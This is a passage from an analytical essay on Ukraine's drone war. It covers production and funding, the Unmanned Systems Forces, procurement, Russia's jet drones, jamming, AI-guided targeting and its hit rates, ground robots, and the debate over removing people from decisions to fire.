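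A lack of money has therefore limited production more than a lack of factory space. Ukraine put its defence needs for 2026 at $120 billion and sought half of it from partners, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*. Deputy defence minister Mstyslav Banik has told NATO lawmakers that Ukraine could make 20 million drones a year if allies paid for them.

Reliance on China is another weak point. OSW found that China made 98 per cent of the light drones Ukraine imported in 2024, nearly 600,000 of them, and that Ukrainian manufacturers also depend on China for motors, batteries and electronics. OSW doubts that Beijing could easily cut Ukraine off, because most of the goods arrive through third countries. Poland's drone exports to Ukraine, for example, rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. An embargo on Ukraine alone would do little,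 and OSW thinks an embargo on every country is unlikely.

Drone quality is uneven because much of the industry grew out of volunteer-funded home workshops. Small, scattered workshops are hard for Russia to bomb and can tailor drones to particular units. But they work to different standards, and the Unmanned Systems Forces alone fly more than 250 models. This variety must make repair and training harder, since a crew that knows one model may have to learn another.

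### The Unmanned Systems Forces

Zelenskyy began creating a separate drone branch on 6 February 2024, five days after the essay appeared and two days before he dismissed Zaluzhnyi. He told the public that the branch was "not a matter of the future" and had to bring results soon, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine to establish new Armed Forces branch for unmanned systems* (2024) reported. In decree 51/2024, however, he only instructed the cabinet and the General Staff to consider creating the branch and to send proposals to the National Security and Defence Council, according to RBC-Ukraine.

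The decree came five days after the essay but was probably not a response to it. That is very little time to prepare such a decision, and Zaluzhnyi did not ask for a separate branch in either text, though he predicted in the full paper that drones would change the structure of the armed forces. More likely, he and the president's staff were drawing on the same discussions. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian Armed Forces create separate branch dedicated to drones*, the new branch's tasks included special units, faster training, more production, innovation and new ways of using drones, which covers four of Zaluzhnyi's six parts.

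Ukraine formally established the Unmanned Systems Forces on 11 June 2024, about three weeks before the five months ended, to coordinate air, sea and ground systems. Janes, a defence publisher, called them the world's first force of this kind. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi was their first commander. So Ukraine had the organisation in time, but three weeks was hardly enough time for it to master the new operations Zaluzhnyi wanted.

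In February 2025 the military also launched the Drone Line, which brought together five of its most effective drone units to create a zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep where Russian troops could not operate. Robert Brovdi, a businessman until 2022, led one of the five, Magyar's Birds. Brovdi replaced Sukharevskyi in mid-2025, and the Drone Line became part of the Unmanned Systems Forces.

OSW attributes the change mainly to Oleksandr Syrskyi, Zaluzhnyi's successor. In its interpretation, Syrskyi did not want to work with an ambitious and respected younger officer and preferred a commander who depended on him. Part of OSW's account does not fit the record, since it credits Sukharevskyi with initiating the branch in summer 2024, several months after Zelenskyy's decree.

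Brovdi was still in command in late 2026. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports his figures of 13,468 Russian soldiers hit in September, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November. In early December the force announced a daily record of 875, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record* (2026). These are the force's own numbers, though it checks each hit in DELTA, the military's shared battlefield information system. They exclude hits by drone crews in ordinary brigades and other services, so the total for all Ukrainian drones is higher.

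Weather still limits the force, although Zaluzhnyi wrote in the full paper that drones could keep commanders informed "in all weather conditions". Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the force's count of troops hit fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November 2026, when Russian troops attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk.

### Paying for drones and getting them to the front

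Before the essay, drones reached the front mainly through ministry contracts and volunteers' fundraising. In February 2024, the state opened some of its purchases to public tender to bring prices down. According to OSW, the state signed contracts that year for 1.6 million drones, costing 114 billion hryvnias, but only 15.4 billion, about 14 per cent, went through open tenders. It kept the rest secret under wartime rules. OSW links this secrecy to corruption scandals that reportedly involved senior officials.

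In December 2024 the government tried to address uneven quality by requiring technical certificates and an expert's approval for each model. The new paperwork slowed purchases and created more opportunities for bribes. This was close to the opposite of the flexible system Zaluzhnyi had asked for, although the quality problem was real.

Direct buying began in summer 2025, about a year after the five months ended. Brigades in the most important sectors can order FPV drones from approved suppliers through an online platform called DOT-Chain Defence. At first the ministry approved only about a dozen manufacturers. Central purchasing was still the norm in 2025, when the platform supplied 200,000 drones and the ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million, mostly under direct contracts with manufacturers.

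Ukraine also rewards units for confirmed hits. Crews submit video, earn "e-Points" based on the type of target and spend them on equipment in an online market that Brave1 runs. Zelenskyy presented e-Points as a way to assess drone units in a January 2026 speech, *Ukraine Must Maintain Leadership and Prevail in Every Cycle of Technological Development*. The scheme moves equipment to crews who use it well and gives the army a record of what works. This record is perhaps the nearest thing to the sharing of combat experience that Zaluzhnyi wanted. The scheme probably also favours units with many easy targets over those in quiet or foggy sectors.

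Ukraine's total spending on drones is hard to establish. OSW reports a 2025 budget of 775 billion hryvnias ($18.5 billion) for Ukrainian-made drones, but the figure may include other weapons, since it is nearly seven times the value of the 2024 contracts and output only roughly doubled in 2025. The funding is also uncertain over the long term. Manufacturers at the November 2026 discussion could plan at most half a year ahead, and LB.ua reported that the state itself still regarded long-term contracts as a fantasy. Companies therefore have little reason to build large factories or develop their own motors.

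### Russia's response

Zaluzhnyi had warned that Russia would look for ways to regain the initiative, and it began by copying Ukraine's organisation. Later in 2024, Putin announced a separate drone branch. In *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*, the Institute for the Study of War judged that Moscow was probably trying to catch up with Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, and that central control might make Russian drone units less effective. That was too hopeful in at least one case, as OSW credits Rubikon, an elite Russian drone formation, with a significant part in Russia's gains in Donetsk region in 2025.

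Putin said that Russian industry had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, fewer than Ukraine's 2.2 million. But Russia has been better at concentrating on a few designs and making them in quantity. "Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale," a Ukrainian military spokesperson said in September 2026 (Mukhina, 2026). The Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media estimates in *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000 a Month?* that Russia took about two and a half years to reach that rate with the Geran-4 and Geran-5. These are faster, jet-powered successors to the Shahed-type drones it fires at Ukrainian cities.

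Russia launched five times as many jet drones in July 2026 as in June. By late September, Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of jet drones, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). Zelenskyy said that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. That is about eleven times the $1.1 billion drone deal that Ukraine signed with the European Union in 2026.

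In July, Zelenskyy had said Ukraine could now out-produce Russia in technological weapons over the long term, Radio Svoboda reported. But in September he said a lack of money, rather than engineering, was holding back interceptors against the jet drones. Dozens of companies were working on the problem, but nobody had paid for production on the scale Ukraine needed, according to Zoria's *Money, not engineering, is what stands between Ukraine and Russia's fastest drones* (2026).

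### Zaluzhnyi's London speech of September 2026

Zaluzhnyi discussed jet-powered Shahed drones at a defence technology event in London on 9 September 2026. He called the drone a missile "that is no longer a weapon reserved for the select few", according to NV's *Jet-powered Shahed drones signal shift to cheap machine warfare weapons*. Such weapons were expensive and scarce in the Cold War, but Russia could now fire them in bulk, and a defender who used a much costlier interceptor against each one would struggle to keep up. According to the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua (2026), he concluded that future wars would depend both on who had the better technology and on who could make advanced weapons cheaply and in large numbers.

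In February 2024 Zaluzhnyi had proposed cheap drones as a way for Ukraine to strike without expensive missiles. By 2026 he was describing what happens when Russia does the same. He now asked for long-term private investment and clear arrangements for cooperation with Britain and other partners, rather than a state system that Ukraine could build in months. He said Ukraine had built much of a modern arms industry but still imported many components, which limited how far the industry could expand. In his own text of the speech, he also warned that individual technologies would not win the war without a strategy for wearing down Russia's ability to continue it.

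*Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026), from the independent Russian outlet Meduza, disputes part of this. It argues that the jet models lack the main advantage of the earlier Gerans, their low price, and that the contest is draining both countries' budgets. Zaluzhnyi was comparing them with Cold War missiles and Meduza with propeller drones, so both can be right. But if each new generation costs more than the last, the side with more money regains an advantage, and Ukraine is back in the kind of spending contest that cheap drones were supposed to help it avoid.

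## Electronic warfare, robots and artificial intelligence

The main benefit Zaluzhnyi claimed for unmanned systems in February 2024 was remote control, which works only while the operator and the machine can communicate. Two of the operations in *On the Modern Design of Military Operations in the Russo-Ukrainian War* would secure that connection: control of the "radio-electronic situation" and creation of a "digital field". The two robotic operations would depend on that connection. His account of Russian jamming, written three months earlier, shows how hard it would be to keep the machines connected.

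### Russian jamming

Russia made electronic warfare a separate branch of its forces in 2009, as Zaluzhnyi wrote in the Economist paper. By late 2023 it was mass-producing small "trench" jammers for frontline units. Near Kupiansk and Bakhmut it had built layers of jamming equipment that constantly moved, presumably so that it was harder to find and destroy.

Ukraine was deploying a nationwide system called Pokrova, which can block satellite navigation signals or replace them with false ones, so that a Russian missile or drone miscalculates its position. Volunteers had also supplied Ukrainian soldiers with trench jammers, but these sometimes disrupted Ukraine's own drones. Zaluzhnyi wanted the army to better coordinate the use of these jammers.

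Zaluzhnyi was blunter in a London speech on 25 April 2025, which the newsletter nativecpeaker published in full. He said the effectiveness of expensive missiles and precision munitions had "dropped to zero" because of jamming. That is an exaggeration, since both armies still use missiles effectively, but he had reason to call electronic warfare perhaps the most important field for new technology. He said an army had to create a digital field and then protect it from the enemy.

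### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

An ordinary FPV drone needs one radio link to receive the pilot's commands and another to send back video. Drones that fly farther often need satellite navigation too. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough at the receiver, the real signal is lost.

Distance usually favours the jammer, because a radio signal weakens with the square of distance. Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, and a jammer on the target vehicle is 100 metres from it. If both transmit at the same power, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's. Better antennas, relay drones and changes of frequency all help the pilot, but the jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches its target. Trees and hills may also block the pilot's signal when the drone descends to attack.

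Engineers can therefore look for a link that jammers cannot reach, or give the drone software that lets it operate without one. A drone without satellite navigation has to find its own way. If it loses contact with the pilot near the target, it has to finish the approach alone, and if it loses contact before anyone has chosen a target, it has to choose one or abandon the mission. Letting software choose the target is a much bigger step than letting it finish an approach, because it replaces the pilot's judgement as well as the pilot's steering.

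Zaluzhnyi followed this reasoning in a September 2025 essay, which the Kyiv Post reprinted in English. He called communications one of the main weak links on the battlefield, so he expected drones to process information and make most decisions on board, with central control used only in exceptional cases.

### Cable or software

Fibre-optic drones receive commands and send video through a thin cable that unreels behind them, so there is no radio signal to jam. According to Euromaidan Press' summer 2025 article *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Russia began using them in 2024, and they eventually helped it retake most of the ground it had lost in Kursk region. Ukraine had dropped its own early cable drones in favour of AI guidance.

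The cable's length limits the drone's range, and the spool's weight leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The cable can also snag or break. Every drone still needs a pilot, but the pilot can watch the target until impact.

Terminal guidance software works only over the last stretch of the flight, once the camera can see the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the average distance at which drones recognised targets in combat as 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and the longest as 2 kilometres. The drone still needs a radio link or some other way of getting that close. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government programme Brave1, said a simple targeting system costs about $150 per drone.

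By summer 2025, fibre-optic control had done better than AI targeting. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics were "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations. A drone pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled to follow a vehicle over uneven ground.

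Ukraine tried AI guidance on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software company Twist Robotics, blamed a company that had sold cheap kits without training. Sakharchuk had a commercial reason to blame a competitor, and pilots' complaints suggest the technology was also weak.

Cable does not ease a shortage of pilots, however. Euromaidan Press reports that a person struggles to fly more than five drones at once, while software might one day control hundreds. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. For an army short of people, needing fewer pilots and less training may eventually matter more than resistance to jamming.

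### What "autonomous" means

Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, and CSIS found that Ukrainians often call any unmanned system autonomous. The functions below differ mainly in how much of the decision a person makes.

| Function | What the software does | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal guidance | Follows a target, usually one a person has chosen, and steers the drone into it | Large-scale use from March 2024, with mixed results |
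| Navigation without satellites | Finds the way by other means, such as comparing the camera's view with a map | A Czech company has delivered hundreds of drones that can do this |
| Target recognition | Picks out likely targets in the camera's picture | Average range of 1 kilometre in combat |
| Coordinated groups | Lets several drones decide which strikes first and adapt if one fails | More than 100 missions with one company's software by summer 2025 |
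| Selection of targets without a person | Finds, chooses and attacks a target after launch | CSIS found that systems typically did not do all of this |

The American military uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for the last row. Recognition and selection are technically similar. A program that can draw a box around a tank and wait for the pilot to confirm the target could also attack without waiting.

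The program has to be right far more often in the second case, because nobody will catch its mistakes. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, told Euromaidan Press that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. Lyuba Shipovich, who leads a volunteer organisation that works on drones, said that AI targeting worked best 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed targets such as radars and jamming stations. Units generally avoided it at the front, where drones need more precision and might hit their own side.

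AI also played a limited role in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack. It did not choose the targets, and Shipovich said that it mainly stabilised the drones and kept them on course.

### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

The most widely quoted claim for AI guidance is that it raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The claim comes from CSIS, which drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Some interviewees sell the technology. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, also gives a hit rate of around 80 per cent with AI guidance, but puts the rate without it much higher, at 30–50 per cent. It is unclear where that baseline comes from.

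CSIS's figures are not quite consistent. It says autonomous navigation makes success three to four times more likely, which implies a baseline success rate of about 20 per cent. It also says one or two drones can replace eight or nine, which implies a baseline of about 12 per cent. Jamming and pilots' skill vary so much that there may be no single baseline, and Makarchuk said in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets kept falling. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a hit with AI guidance may be less precise than a hit by a skilled pilot.

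The cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the hit rate. The 2024 state contracts that OSW counted work out at an average of about $1,700 per drone. That average covers many types, and a small FPV drone is probably cheaper. Adding Makarchuk's $150 and taking the middle of each published range gives the following:

| Source of hit rates | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
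| CSIS | 15% hit, $11,300 per hit | 75% hit, $2,500 per hit |
| Kirichenko | 40% hit, $4,300 per hit | 80% hit, $2,300 per hit |

AI guidance cuts the cost of a hit by almost four-fifths or by slightly less than half, depending on the baseline. Even at Kirichenko's highest baseline, 50 per cent, the kit would save money on any drone that cost more than $250.

CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, less than 1 per cent of that year's output. If rates of 70 to 80 per cent were typical, Ukraine should have been fitting the software to almost all its drones. Slow procurement could explain part of the shortfall, but soldiers who had paid for upgrades and been disappointed also stopped buying them. The rates were therefore probably achieved with good software, trained crews and suitable targets.

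### Robots on the ground

Ukraine came close to Zaluzhnyi's "robotic search and strike operation" in December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones attacked Russian positions without infantry. Some vehicles cleared mines and others fired machine guns, while the drones supported them from above. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines remotely. CSIS also found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

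The surviving robots destroyed the Russian positions and then went back behind Ukrainian lines. Holding ground, which seems to be what Zaluzhnyi meant by robotic control of a crisis area, is harder because a robot has to stay supplied and working for days while enemy drones look for it.

Ground robots have become very important for supply and evacuation, but they are expensive to replace. In October 2025 the opposition member of parliament Sofiia Fedina read out a soldier's appeal for more of them, which the Ukrainian magazine Універсум (2025) printed. The soldier wrote that robots did all the work in place of infantry on that part of the front, but that Russian FPV drones destroyed up to five a week, even with luck. Fedina said each robot cost around 300,000 hryvnias and that volunteers paid for them. Replacing five a week would cost about 1.5 million hryvnias, or some $36,000.

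Zaluzhnyi wrote in his September 2025 essay that unmanned and autonomous systems could not yet replace people at scale. Russia's repeated attacks by small groups of infantry still required a small number of trained soldiers in forward positions. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline in Ukraine reduced to "robotic kill zone," Zaluzhnyi says* reported him saying that robots now carried out individual assaults and even took prisoners.

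Such assaults do not seem to be routine yet. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, launched an "Army of Robots" project. It aimed to have a humanoid robot in combat within six months and to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Fedorov would be unlikely to set the second goal if Ukraine were already taking positions this way regularly.

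### Zaluzhnyi's forecasts about AI

Zaluzhnyi's February 2024 texts did not mention artificial intelligence, but it was central to the foreword he wrote that autumn. There he named "autonomous guidance using neural networks" alongside the new navigation and communication links that he expected to weaken jamming. That forecast has held up well, although control by cable, which he did not name, succeeded before neural networks did. He also foresaw autonomous swarms of cheap drones making large attacks on infrastructure. Both countries now attack infrastructure with large numbers of drones, but these fly planned routes and are not swarms in his sense. CSIS reported that true swarms, whose members communicate and make decisions together, did not yet exist.

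Zaluzhnyi's most dramatic forecast was that people might be "fully or partially removed" from decisions about attacking targets and from steering the weapons. He gave no date, but Euromaidan Press later reported that he had predicted this would happen by 2027.

The date seems to come from an interview of 20 November 2024, which Ukrainska Pravda's *Valerii Zaluzhnyi, ex-Commander-in-Chief* (2024) transcribes. Zaluzhnyi said there that the current technological leap would end in 2027, and that the two sides could then begin to accumulate the new weapons, which would be "totally ruthless". He expected that large offensives might become possible again around 2027 or later. Innovation showed little sign of slowing in late 2026, when Russia was still introducing new jet drones.

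In April 2025 Zaluzhnyi treated AI mostly as an advantage to seize. In *How drones, data, and AI transformed our military*, an article for the American site Defense One, he praised Ukraine's DELTA system for using AI to sort reports, satellite images and drone video into one picture. This use is less contentious than AI targeting and probably more mature. Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, also said in 2025 that AI was most useful for processing huge amounts of data, and he expected real combat robots within the next decade.

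Zaluzhnyi went further in the London speech later that month. He said that adopting AI quickly, including in combat systems "without human control", would give an army an advantage in quality and quantity. He thought Ukraine's enemies would need no more than three years to revise their doctrine and organisation, or five for large-scale changes. That would be by 2028 or 2030, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

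By September 2025 he was more worried. He wrote that AI would produce semi-autonomous and then fully autonomous strike systems, which would pose a new level of threat to anyone on the battlefield. In his view, human training could not match the speed and accuracy of an AI-controlled robot. He gave no date for these systems either. He hoped that similar onboard systems might also protect soldiers, which helps explain why he wanted Ukraine to master a technology he feared.

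### The decision to fire

By autumn 2026, some Ukrainian drones were completing attacks without an operator's help. Radio Svoboda headlined a report on the army's use of AI "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". One speaker in the report said that a person might not see the target, while the AI could detect it from a kilometre away and guide the drone to it. This goes beyond following a target that a pilot has marked. A person still launches the drone and decides where to send it, so it may fall short of a weapon that searches for targets without human direction.

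Zelenskyy warned in September 2026 that AI could start making decisions on the battlefield the following year, and said the war should end before that happened, RBC-Ukraine reported. Experts who spoke to the same outlet in October mostly thought the change was already under way. The Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, which represents arms manufacturers, said AI was now routine in the war, but that in most combat systems the algorithm only detects and calculates, while a commander or operator makes the final decision to fire. Dmytro Sofyna, who runs the AI company Winstars.AI, expected the biggest change to be in speed, because software can skip the stages where people pass on and assess information (RBC-Ukraine).

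Saving that time is also the main drawback, because someone might notice a mistake during those stages. Human rights advocates warn that weaker limits could lead to more civilian deaths and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The errors Volkov described in 2025 support their warning. Software has probably improved since then, but an error rate that is tolerable when a pilot is watching could be terrible across thousands of unsupervised drones.

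The argument from national survival starts with Russia's far larger population. CSIS calls removing soldiers from direct combat an "existential necessity" for Ukraine. Ukraine also cannot assume that Russia would match its restraint. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the problem as a balance between survival, autonomy and ethics.

The need to survive jamming is a strong argument for navigation and terminal guidance, which let a drone complete an attack that a person has chosen. It is a weaker argument for letting the drone choose the target, at least while cable offers another way around jamming. Human control can mean approving a target before contact is lost, in which case the pilot has made the decision even if software completes the attack. It can also mean stopping a drone's bad choice, which requires a working link at that moment,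 and jamming may have cut it. Limits on the area, time and type of target would help, particularly when the targets are radars and other fixed equipment far from civilians.

In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had jointly removed key provisions on controlling AI weapons from a text being negotiated at the United Nations in Geneva, according to *1680. dzień wojny. Sztuczna inteligencja i roboty na polu walki* (Fiszer and Fiszer, 2026). The United States was also revising its own rules on autonomous weapons.

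Zaluzhnyi has both promoted military robots and warned about the dangers of robots and AI. In the November 2024 interview he said that psychologists urgently had to define the areas where AI must not interfere, "otherwise we will lose our humanity", and that lawyers had to create protections. In February 2026 he told Chatham House that robots would make armies effective without human involvement and so reduce casualties. The Russian site Lenta.ru reported that he compared robots to nuclear weapons at a press conference at the Ukraine Crisis Media Center in August 2026. New Geopolitics' *Next Era of Warfare, Next Era in Geopolitics* summarises his view that autonomous combat systems could become as dangerous as nuclear arms or more dangerous, and that technological progress would drive their spread whatever governments agreed. He has called for limits on AI, but he did not propose in any of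 these statements that a person should have to approve every strike.
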